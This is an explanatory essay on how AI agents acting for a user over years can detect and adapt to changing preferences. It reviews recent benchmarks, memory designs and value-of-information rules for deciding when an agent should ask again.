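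The agent needs evidence that would differ between the two causes. A cash shortage should reduce Maya's other spending too, while a new dislike of restaurants should not affect her clothes shopping. The agent can also wait to see whether the change lasts. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025), a study of a standard change detector, covers "transient" changes, in which the data later return to their original pattern, and gives a test for them. Until the data return, a transient change looks the same as a lasting one. Suppose the agent knows that any cash shortage will be over after three months, and Maya then rejects two more dinners. The probability of a lasting change rises to 0.95, but Maya has waited three months for the agent to adapt. Asking her might have settled the matter on the first evening, though it would have interrupted her.

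Assuming that the rejections are independent can also overstate the evidence for a change. If all three proposals were for the same noisy restaurant, the second and third rejections add very little. Counting all three as one rejection gives a probability of change of only 0.24, even without the cash shortage.

### Choices the agent never sees

Maya has kept making choices so far, but the more she delegates, the fewer she makes. Delegation breaks two assumptions in the analysis by Son and colleagues: that there are some comparisons in every period, and that the comparisons cover the possible options widely enough.

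The options an agent shows Maya limit what it can learn from her choice of flight. The direct flight costs 120 dollars more than the connection and saves five hours, so if she chooses it, the agent can infer that she values an hour at more than 24 dollars. If the agent shows her only two eight-hour connections, one for 200 dollars and one for 230, it can't learn how much she values an hour. She will probably take the cheaper one, and the agent may count this as further evidence that she likes cheap flights. To find out whether its estimate of her preferences is wrong, the agent has to include some options that look worse on that estimate.

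Some preferences rarely come up, which gives an agent few chances to notice that they have changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users, some of whose preferences change without any explicit sign. The test ensures that each changed preference matters in at least three later sessions, because otherwise the change could not affect anything the assistant did. Real delegation has no such guarantee. If Maya takes one family holiday a year and her taste in holidays changes, her agent will need three years to see three occasions where the change matters.

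Corrections can make up for missing choices if the principal gives them. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) proved that if a user's preferences change and the agent never uses feedback on what it has done, its expected errors grow in proportion to the number of tasks. They also proved that if the user corrects the first error after each change, the agent makes about one error per change.

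They also tested agents on simulated household tasks. An agent that could ask questions before acting but received no corrections afterward succeeded in 54.1% of tasks at first. After the users' preferences changed, it succeeded in 35.7%, which was worse than an agent with no memory (44.8%). It rarely asked again because its notes contained a clear but outdated answer. With both questions and corrections, the agent reached 68.8%. In a shopping task, the agent without corrections beat the one without memory by 56.0% to 27.0%, so old notes are not always worse than none. The simulated users reliably objected when the agent got something wrong, which real people often don't do.

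Maya's silence about a booking may mean that she approves of it, that she never looked, or that she dislikes it but has given up objecting. Suppose she opens one notice in ten and objects to half of the bookings she sees that are based on an outdated preference. She will say nothing about 95% of such bookings. After 20 bookings without an objection, the odds that the preference is outdated have fallen only to about 36% of what they were, but an agent that counts silence as approval would have recorded 20 confirmations. If Maya has stopped opening the notices altogether, her silence gives the agent no information, however long it lasts.

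### Choices or written instructions

If choices are so scarce, the agent might do better to rely on what Maya writes. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two kinds of evidence in an experiment with 267 US adults. Participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, for example a sure payment or a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf, and afterward made 13 new choices themselves. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices, one from the participant's earlier choices and the other from the written instructions. A bonus payment could depend on either agent's decisions, so participants had a reason to write carefully.

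| What the agent had to go on | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| The participant's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The gap between agents given earlier choices and agents given written instructions is statistically clear but small, and much of the agents' success came from knowing what people in general tend to choose. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions, but they had to be hard ones. Two easy choices, on which almost everyone agrees, brought the agent only to 68%. This is encouraging for Maya's agent, because it suggests that seeing a couple of her hard choices could help it as much as a page of instructions.

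The instructions fell short mainly because people had trouble describing their own preferences. When Claude wrote the instructions from a participant's earlier choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about the same as when the agent used the choices directly. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, written instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest tied. Ellis and Huang also asked participants which of the two agents should decide for them. Leaving out the ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. So Maya may not know whether her agent should rely on her written instructions or her past choices.

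The experiment took 27 minutes on average, so it can't show how either kind of evidence becomes outdated. The instructions and choices were equally recent, and the participants had little time to change. Over five years, Maya's choices could reflect her new preferences, while an instruction from the first afternoon stays the same until she rewrites it. But the participants had to make all 13 choices themselves, while Maya has handed that work to her agent. Lotteries with stated odds are also much simpler than household decisions, and they don't test a case like her belief about flying, where she might say one thing but keep doing another for a while.

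Ellis and Huang gave some agents both the choices and the written instructions. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49%. Nobody's preferences had changed in these cases, and newer models may behave differently. But if the models differ in the same way when an instruction is out of date, how long Maya's agent keeps booking cheap connections could depend on which company's model it runs on.

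## Do current AI systems notice when a preference is out of date?

Maya can tell her agent that her preference has changed ("I'd rather fly direct now"), or she can mention that her baby was born and leave the agent to infer what she now wants. Current models usually handle a plain statement, but they often fail to infer a new preference from an event, and a memory of her old preferences can make the failure worse.

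### Changes the user states

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, tested whether models can keep track of plainly stated changes. They gave models successive values of one variable, such as a meal preference that moves from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and then asked for the current value with the whole history in context. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly in long texts without updates, but made 333 errors when the text also contained old values. In 331 of them, it returned an old value of the right variable. Stronger models can handle far more revisions. When the text contained 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Maya will revise her flight preference far fewer times than that, so a strong model should keep track of the changes she states plainly.

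Models had more trouble when the current state depended on a long chain of steps. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations from warehouses and software releases. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, though nine of its responses ran into a length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received a snapshot of the current state instead. Five years of bookings, refunds and amended instructions would make a similar log, so Maya's agent needs to keep an accurate running summary of the current state.

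The new value was often still available inside the model. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the current value from 21 candidates. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%. The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier word affects the answer and which favored the old values. Moving a mention of an old preference closer to the question raised Qwen's share of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%, even though the text labeled the preference as historical. GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position. With a weak model, a note in Maya's file that she "used to prefer cheap connections" might therefore make the agent choose them more often.

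### Changes a life event implies

Li and colleagues used their 13-week survey to set how often preferences change in HorizonBench. Their program sets a simulated user's preferences and the dates when they change, then has a language model write six months of matching conversations. When a life event changes a preference, the user talks about the event without stating the new preference. One user, a restaurant owner in Philadelphia, wants to be comforted with stories after a breakup in September. By late November, after a fire at her restaurant and a national award, she wants step-by-step plans. In December she asks for help feeling confident before a radio debate, and the model being tested has to choose among five replies. One tells a story, which fits her old preference, and another gives her three steps, which fits her current one.

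It isn't obvious that a fire and an award would make anyone want plans. Li and colleagues tested such inferences on people, using 60 of the questions. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose among five possible new preferences. A majority picked the intended one on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 70%. So most of the changes are reasonable to infer. But the annotators had an easier task than the models, which had to find the event in a history about as long as a 400-page book.

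The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history, or 9.4% of the candidates. When they also included questions that only three or four of the five got wrong, the average score rose by 11.9 points. The 52.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant would serve Maya correctly.

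All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 points (25.1% against 27.9%). Most of the errors must therefore have some other cause, such as overlooking the relevant passage. When the models got a changed preference wrong, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time on average. Every model exceeded the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. But the excess comes almost entirely from the questions written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% for questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. These numbers alone are weak evidence that models tend to stick to old preferences.

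The multiple-choice format may hide some of the problem, however. On a different test, Guo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or picked from a list. But 82.1% of its failures used old preferences when it wrote the answers, compared with 29.4% when it picked them. An agent that books flights is closer to the model writing its own answers, because it isn't given a list to pick from.

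Most of the 25 models are more than a year old, but Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with two newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They used 200 questions and varied what the models could read.

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
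| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history down to a few pages didn't help, so its length wasn't causing the models' failures. The added sentence did help, and a paraphrase that never mentioned the new preference helped nearly as much. When the models were given only the relevant conversations, the old preference made up 52% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers and 56% of Gemini's, by Li and colleagues' counts. These figures are much stronger evidence than the 29.2% that the models keep using old preferences.

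Yet GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even after the user had stated the change. Unclear replies may explain part of this. When the two models had to identify the preference behind a single reply, they were right only about 82% of the time. The subject matter also differs from Maya's. About three quarters of the occasions in HorizonBench involve emotional support, shared storytelling or romantic conversation, so it mainly tests how people like an assistant to talk to them rather than how well a model would revise a grocery order or a travel budget.

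### Recognizing a change and acting on it

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "implicit conflict" for cases where a later message implies, given ordinary knowledge of the world, that an earlier belief about the user is now false, but no message states this. Sometimes both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In other cases, a change in one fact affects another, as when a user who cycles to work mentions breaking a leg but says nothing about the bike. Maya's baby is an example of the second kind, because it makes her time more valuable and so changes which flight she wants.

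The test has 400 such scenarios, placed in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), with three questions for each. The direct question asks whether the user still cycles to work. The false-premise question assumes the old belief is still true, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The practical question asks for a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best existing model at 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%.

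| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, knock-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| False premise | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Practical | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

The false-premise results are the most worrying for long delegation, because standing instructions contain many premises. "Renew my usual airline membership" assumes that Maya still flies. Gemini nearly always recognized an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but it usually complied with a request that assumed the same fact was still true. A principal who checks her agent by asking what it knows about her could therefore trust it too much.

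Chao and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers, and it agreed with human markers 95.8% of the time. The scenarios are more open to doubt. In one, the user finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat, and the model should conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. A careful human reader might think the user was on holiday. In another, the user's broken leg will heal, so the agent should stop suggesting the bike for now but keep the cycling preference. Deleting it would be the same mistake as taking Maya's months of illness for a new taste for staying at home. Both tested models date from early 2026, and newer ones may score higher.

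### Why a memory search misses the event

An agent can't reread five years of messages before every booking, so many memory systems search for a few relevant passages instead. One method, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Another converts the request and each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts on similar topics get similar vectors. The system then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the request's.

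Suppose Maya's agent has to book her monthly trip to the client. Either method will easily find the sentence "I'd rather take a cheap connection than pay for a direct flight." Neither is likely to find "She arrived on Tuesday and we're all exhausted," which shares no important words with the request and is about a different topic. To connect the two, the agent has to reason that a new parent may want to get home sooner, but the search happens before that reasoning can start. Improving the search for passages about flights would only make it find the outdated preference more reliably.

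Li and colleagues could measure how often a search found the relevant life event because their program records which conversation contains each event. When BM25, a keyword search method, picked ten passages, it found the event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1%. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history, 42.2% with BM25, about 40% with vector search and 42.8% with the ten most recent passages. Across the five models in this comparison, searching also raised the share of wrong answers that matched the old preference, from about 30% to between 37% and 47%. Mem0, a product that uses a language model to write memories as conversations arrive, did no better than the full history. The model has to select which details to keep without seeing the questions they will be needed for.

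Finding the new information isn't always enough. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For the direct questions, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first 88.2% of the time. LightMem could have resolved the conflict earlier, when the new evidence arrived. It retrieved the matching old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so it stored both entries with nothing to show which was current.

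### Memories that retire old entries

An agent with an outdated memory entry can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user whose preferences reverse. After the reversal, an agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every entry searchable, chose correctly 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. A fixed program made these choices, so the result shows what happens when an agent follows whatever its memory returns, but not how often a language model would do that. The score without memory was presumably high because recent feedback was enough to determine the right answer.

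The paper also gives a condition for this. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns the outdated entry and η the probability that the agent then follows it. Keeping the entry raises the error rate by at least ξη compared with withdrawing it. If the search returns Maya's old flight rule nine times in ten and the agent follows it in half of those cases, the error rate rises by at least 45 percentage points. The agent would do better with no memory if the rest of its memory lowers the error rate by less than that. This fits the mixed results of Liang and colleagues, whose agents did worse with old notes than with none in one task and better in another.

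The remedy in TEPA is to file each entry under a key, such as "flights to the client", and count the later evidence for and against it. With s observations in support and f in conflict, the estimated chance that the entry still holds is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The agent withdraws the entry if its estimated success rate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. If Maya's first twelve trips all had connections and so supported her old rule, she would have to take 30 direct flights before the estimate fell below 0.3. At one trip a month, that would take two and a half years. A second rule therefore withdraws the entry if its recent success rate drops below 0.34. If the agent looks only at the last three trips, two direct flights are enough. Maya might also take two direct flights because she was in a hurry for two months, so it matters that the agent archives the old entry and can restore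 it.

A version that also tried out new entries before relying on them made the right choice 87.2% of the time after the reversal. Over the whole simulation it scored 91.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the score without memory. In that test, TEPA prevented harm without adding any benefit. It helped much more in a simulation where an agent had to learn which software tool worked and the answer later reversed. After that reversal it scored 95.0%, against 30.9% without memory. When the new fact was stated outright, overwriting the old one worked equally well.

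Success depends on the keys being correct. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them in the tool simulation, the success rate fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. Maya's situation is harder because the agent would file the birth of her child under "family" and her flight rule under "travel", so it would never count the birth as evidence against the rule.

Chao and colleagues designed their own memory system, CUPMEM, for such cases. When new information arrives, a language model identifies which other areas of the user's life it might affect and reviews the old entries there. It then keeps each entry, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. The last option suits the birth of Maya's child well, because the birth makes "cheap over quick" doubtful without showing what should replace it.

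CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. With CUPMEM, the model answered about 90% of the direct questions correctly. On questions with false premises, its score rose from 0% to 78% when both messages concerned the same fact, and to 75% on knock-on changes. On practical requests it scored only 32% and 43% respectively, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any special memory. Labels seem better at stopping an agent from accepting outdated claims than at helping it form a suitable plan. The same researchers designed the memory and the test, so the result needs confirming on somebody else's questions.

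### A valid preference in the wrong situation

If Maya's father is suddenly in the hospital, her agent should book the direct flight, even in the first year, when she still prefers cheap flights to quick ones. Her preference hasn't changed, but it shouldn't decide this booking. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested that kind of judgment with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same remembered preference, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

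The eight models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. When they wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs and handled both situations properly in only 3.6% to 18.3%. One pair is about a user who refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand. In the first situation, the user is at a counter in a market and wants help choosing a drink. In the second, the user's prepaid wristband has only enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. When it could choose from four prepared replies, it picked the one recommending the plain coffee.

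The models generally did better with prepared replies. Claude Opus 5 got both situations right in 66.4% of the pairs, compared with 9.3% when it wrote the answers itself. The two formats have different scoring rules, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but the prepared replies may have helped by showing that setting the preference aside was an option. A stricter instruction to consider whether each preference applied also helped somewhat. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both situations in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%, and its rate of proper answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%.

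Lu and colleagues excluded answers that hedged, such as "choose X if you're alone, but Y if you have company." That makes the results easier to interpret, but many people would find such answers useful, and the models might look better if they were included.

This error can lead an agent that also watches for drift to make the opposite one. If the agent offers Maya a cheap connection when she is traveling to her father's bedside, she will override it. The agent may then take her choice as evidence that she no longer cares about money, and discard a preference she still holds. An agent that can't tell when a preference applies will also misread many of the corrections it receives.

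*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found a similar tension when it tested how four memory systems handle preferences about assistance itself, such as how a user wants the agent to interact with them. The systems that searched for relevant passages did no better than an agent with no memory. A system that kept its notes in files was better at registering changes, but it applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong. The test had only four simulated users, so the ranking could easily change with more users.

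How a conversation is framed may affect whether a model misses a preference change or overrides a preference the user still holds. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) describes a paper in which nine models rarely updated a preference when an event only implied the change. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation reportedly raised accuracy by 52 points, but also made the models more likely to override explicitly stated preferences. An AI wrote the article, which names neither the researchers nor the models, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, formal tests could underestimate both how readily deployed agents update preferences and how often they discard instructions they should have kept.

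### Complete errands

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to Maya's arrangement, in that agents carry out whole tasks. It has 56 simulated users with more than 2,000 preferences between them, and gives agents 66 tools for deliveries, local services and travel. Between tasks, a user may gain, lose or change a preference. The agent learns of this only from scattered conversations and from records of what the user browsed, ordered and reviewed, many of which are irrelevant.

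Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average success rate of 50.3% over four attempts at each task. It succeeded on all four attempts in 33.7% of the tasks, which matters more for an agent with standing authority because it repeats the same kind of errand for years. Its average fell to 45.4% when it had to rely on its own notes instead of the full history, and to 43.0% when it searched stored records. Notes also lowered the scores of the next five best performers, but many weaker models improved with them. Stronger models apparently use a long history better than notes, but the history in these tests is much shorter than five years.

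These scores reflect every kind of failure, from misusing a tool to following an outdated preference, so they don't show how many failures come from drift. Not knowing the user's preferences explains only some of them. When Chen and colleagues told the agents what each user currently wanted, the Claude models still averaged only 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%.

Agents in VitaBench can also ask the user a question, which the multiple-choice tests don't allow. In HorizonBench, a sensible assistant might have asked the restaurant owner whether she wanted a story or a plan, but the model had to pick one. Being able to ask didn't help much. Some of Chen and colleagues' tasks leave out a necessary detail, and the agent has to notice the gap and then ask the user or look the detail up. The Claude models averaged 27.4% on those tasks, compared with 46.0% on the ordinary ones, and agents often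 went ahead without the detail.

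## When should the agent ask again?

Current agents often go ahead without asking, but an agent that checked every booking with Maya would hand back the work she delegated. A question is worth her time only if the answer could change what the agent does. The value of information is the expected improvement in later decisions from learning an answer, before subtracting the time and effort that asking takes. Decision theorists worked out the idea in the 1960s.

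After her child is born, Maya still pays her own fares for her monthly trip. If she would still pay 20 dollars to save an hour of travel, the flight with a connection is better for her than the direct flight by 20 dollars. If she would now pay 40, the direct flight is better by 80 dollars. If the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that she would now pay 40, booking the connection has an expected loss of 8 dollars (10% of 80), and booking the direct flight has an expected loss of 18 dollars (90% of 20). The agent will therefore book the connection, and a truthful answer from Maya would be worth 8 dollars for that trip.

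At a 20% chance of change, the answer is worth 16 dollars, the most it can be worth for one trip. At 50%, where the agent is least certain, the answer is worth only 10 dollars, because the agent would already be booking direct flights and could lose at most 20 dollars if that were wrong. So the preference the agent is least sure of isn't always the one most worth asking about. The agent should also count every decision the answer will affect. A question that takes 20 dollars' worth of Maya's time and attention is never worth asking for a single trip, but at a 10% chance of change, the answer is worth 96 dollars over a year of twelve trips.

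### How often to review a preference

Suppose a preference changes at a rate of r per year, acting on the outdated version costs L dollars per year, and asking costs c dollars. An agent that asks every T years spends c/T per year on questions. The chance of a change between two reviews is about rT. On average the change comes halfway through the interval, so the agent acts on the outdated preference for T/2 years and loses LT/2. Multiplying the chance by the loss and dividing by T gives an average loss of rLT/2 per year, so

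cost per year ≈ c/T + rLT/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (rL))

The approximation works when rT is small, so that a second change before the next review is unlikely.

The table applies the formula to two of Maya's preferences, with r = 0.2 and c = 20 dollars. An outdated flight rule costs her 80 dollars a trip, or roughly 1,000 dollars a year, and we assume the wrong coffee costs her about 2 dollars a week.

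| Preference | Yearly loss if outdated | Best interval | Yearly cost with reviews | Average yearly cost with no review for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights to the client | $1,000 | 5 months | $89 | $368 |
| Brand of coffee | $100 | 17 months | $28 | $37 |

These numbers are only an illustration, because r is a guess. But the square root limits the effect of a wrong guess. If the true rate is twice the agent's guess, the total loss will be only 6% higher than with the best interval, and if the true rate is four times the guess, 25% higher.

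The best interval also depends on the cost of asking. Twenty dollars is an hour of Maya's time at her original weight, so it covers a proper conversation. If a question cost her only 1 dollar, the best interval for flights would shrink to about five weeks, provided she answered just as carefully. An agent that reviewed 50 preferences separately every five months would interrupt her about twice a week. Grouping them into one session would be better, because much of the cost comes from the interruption.

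The formula leaves out irreversible acts. It assumes that losses build up steadily until the next review stops them, but if the agent books a non-refundable family holiday or gives up a nursery place, Maya bears the whole loss at once. The agent has to check with her before acts like these, however recently it held a review.

### Four reasons to ask

The agent can ask again on a scheduled date, after a life event, after unusual behavior by Maya, or before a high-stakes act. In each case, it should ask if the chance that the preference is outdated, multiplied by the loss the answer would prevent, exceeds the burden of asking. Time, life events and unusual behavior raise the chance, and high stakes raise the loss.

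After a life event, the agent could start by assuming a 17.5% chance that related preferences have changed, since several related preferences moved sharply after that share of planned experiences in the HorizonBench survey. A question that costs 20 dollars is then worth asking if it would avoid a loss above about 114 dollars (20/0.175). An outdated flight rule would exceed that loss after two trips, but an outdated coffee preference would take more than a year. So when Maya's child is born, the agent should ask about flights but not coffee. If half of the 17.5% is noise, the threshold doubles to about 229 dollars, which the loss from the flight rule would still exceed after three trips.

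| Trigger | Example | Chance that the preference is outdated | A $20 question pays if it avoids a loss above | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Five months since the last review | 9% | $224 | Most reviews find no change |
| Event | Birth of a child | 17.5% | $114 | Some changes have no visible event |
| Anomaly | Three rejected dinners | 32% | $63 | Maya has to be making choices the agent can see |
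| Stakes | A non-refundable holiday, three months after a review | 5% | $400 | Small repeated losses never reach the threshold |

The 32% comes from the earlier example in which Maya may be short of cash, and the calendar and stakes rows assume r = 0.2.

Maya's turn against flying shows why the agent needs more than one trigger. No event marks the change. The agent could notice an anomaly if she overrides it and takes the train, but if she rarely checks her bookings, a scheduled review may be its first chance to find out. The law already requires some people who manage another person's affairs to conduct such reviews. Maya's review would have to include an open question, such as whether anything new matters to her when she travels.

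When the principal falls ill, the agent should ask at once whether to cancel trips rather than wait for a review. But it should ask only for temporary instructions, give them an end date, and leave the older preferences on record.

The agent's question should also depend on what it doesn't know. *Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, distinguishes two cases. An assistant that is relying on what most people want should ask about the person's general preference, while one that knows the preference but not the situation should ask about the situation. If the doubt comes from a temporarily unreliable sensor, waiting may be better than interrupting. So after the person has rejected three dinners, "Is this a tight month?" may be more useful than "Do you still like restaurants?"

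### REVOIR: weighing a question against acting now

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that makes this calculation for ambiguous requests. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
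2. The model drafts possible questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answers under the different hypotheses, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be.
3. The agent subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. It estimates the value of acting immediately, including what it would learn if the user corrected the result.
5. It asks if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

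The researchers tested REVOIR in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After learning from sample user profiles, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of the users in those profiles and 56% for new users. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Without the sample profiles, it scored about 50%, roughly the same as the agent that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

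In a separate question-answering test, users could sometimes correct a wrong answer afterward. With this option and a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose for every other method. Language models played the users in both tests, so neither test measured how patient real people are.

REVOIR draws the user's intent once, at the start, and holds it fixed. That is reasonable for a task as short as making an omelet, but over five years it would give Maya's answer from the first afternoon as much weight as one from last week. Between bookings, a model of drift would shift some probability from the recorded preference to the alternatives. At r = 0.2, an agent that was certain of Maya's preference right after she answered would be 98% sure a month later, 90% sure after six months and 82% sure after a year. The value of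 asking again would start near zero and grow until it outweighed the burden of asking.

The method would also have to look further ahead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that it considers only one step, so it values an answer only for the current request. An answer about Maya's flights is worth at most 16 dollars per trip, so the method would never ask her a question that costs 20 dollars, even though the answer could save her hundreds of dollars over a year.

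### PAHF: asking first and learning from corrections

In Liang and colleagues' method, Personalized Agents from Human Feedback (PAHF), the agent searches its notes on the user before acting. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks the user and saves the answer. If the user objects to what the agent does, a language model checks whether the objection contains a preference worth keeping and, if so, rewrites the closest note or adds a new one. In the researchers' example, Kate's favorite drink is Coke. When the agent brings her one while she is sleepy, she corrects it because she prefers tea at those times. Later her preference shifts to coffee, and a second correction updates the record.

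To test adaptation, the researchers let the agents learn each simulated user's preferences, changed those preferences, repeated the training requests, and then tested the agents on new requests without feedback. Agents that only asked questions beforehand did badly after the change. Agents that only received corrections scored 68.3% on household tasks and 66.9% on shopping, while agents that did both scored 68.8% and 70.3%. Nearly all of the recovery came from corrections, and the half-point gain on household tasks is within the margin of error. Questions were more useful at the beginning, when the agent knew nothing and would otherwise have had to learn from its mistakes.

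PAHF asks when a note is missing, but not when it is old. Giving each note a review date would fix this, and Maya probably needs it more than the simulated users did. At the rate assumed earlier, she objects to only one in 20 outdated bookings. For a monthly trip, she would take 20 months on average to make her first correction, at a cost of 1,600 dollars, whereas a review could come every five months.

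### How people want to be asked

People seem to agree on when an assistant should check a remembered preference, but not on how. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* reports a study of 500 dialogues in five languages, in which annotators chose between replies that handled such a preference in different ways. They chose the reply that simply acted on the preference 90.4% of the time when it was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was in doubt. Their other choices in the doubtful cases split almost evenly between confirming the old preference (28.4%), asking for missing information (27.0%) and offering options without committing to one (26.6%), with a few for changing course outright.

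The eight models in the study still acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies when the preference was in doubt, and in 52% when the user had already revised it. General instructions about when to use each strategy didn't reliably help, but the models followed instructions 95% of the time when told which strategy to use in a particular reply. This suggests letting a simple program, instead of the model, decide when to ask. The program could track review dates, life events and the money at stake, then tell the model to ask when needed.

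The right threshold also varies with the task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel averaged 2.40, household management 2.09, personal finance 2.07 and emotional support 1.51. Only 15% of the ratings were for handing over an entire task. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes," and the researchers see a general preference for this arrangement. However, participants explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a final say in only 8.8% of the written answers. The tasks were also hypothetical, so the responses don't reflect experience with an agent that asks repeatedly. The survey is better evidence for letting Maya choose when the agent needs her approval than for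 any universal rule.

Agents are poor at learning such settings on their own. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated users changed some of their preferences about assistance after bad experiences. With the best memory system, agents chose the right setting both before and after a change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory. When told the current setting, agents chose correctly 98.3% of the time. Maya's wishes about being asked therefore belong in a list she can see and edit. Even that may not be enough, because agents that had chosen a setting that called for careful questions often asked too few and guessed the rest.

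### Approval without reading

Frequent questions also get worse answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

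Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the results show that an approval can mean little. If Maya noticed an outdated preference only 13.6% of the time, a 20-dollar question after a life event would have to prevent a loss of about 840 dollars, rather than 114, to pay for itself.

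The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Plans may need changing more often than single commands do, but people may also read them more carefully. The second possibility is a reason to show Maya the rule behind her bookings once or twice a year instead of asking her to approve every flight.

### When the principal has no answer yet

Maya may read the question carefully and still not know the answer, because a few weeks after the birth she has little basis for saying what an hour away from home is worth. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. It uses a distinction from economics between three kinds of product features: those people can judge when asked, such as price; those they can judge only after seeing examples; and those they can judge only after an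 explanation, such as the difference between two fabrics.

In a small study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and the features they needed help with varied from person to person. When participants asked for examples, they went on to state a preference in 85% of cases. When they asked for an explanation, they did so in 75%. However, the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, so some participants may have made one up to finish the task.

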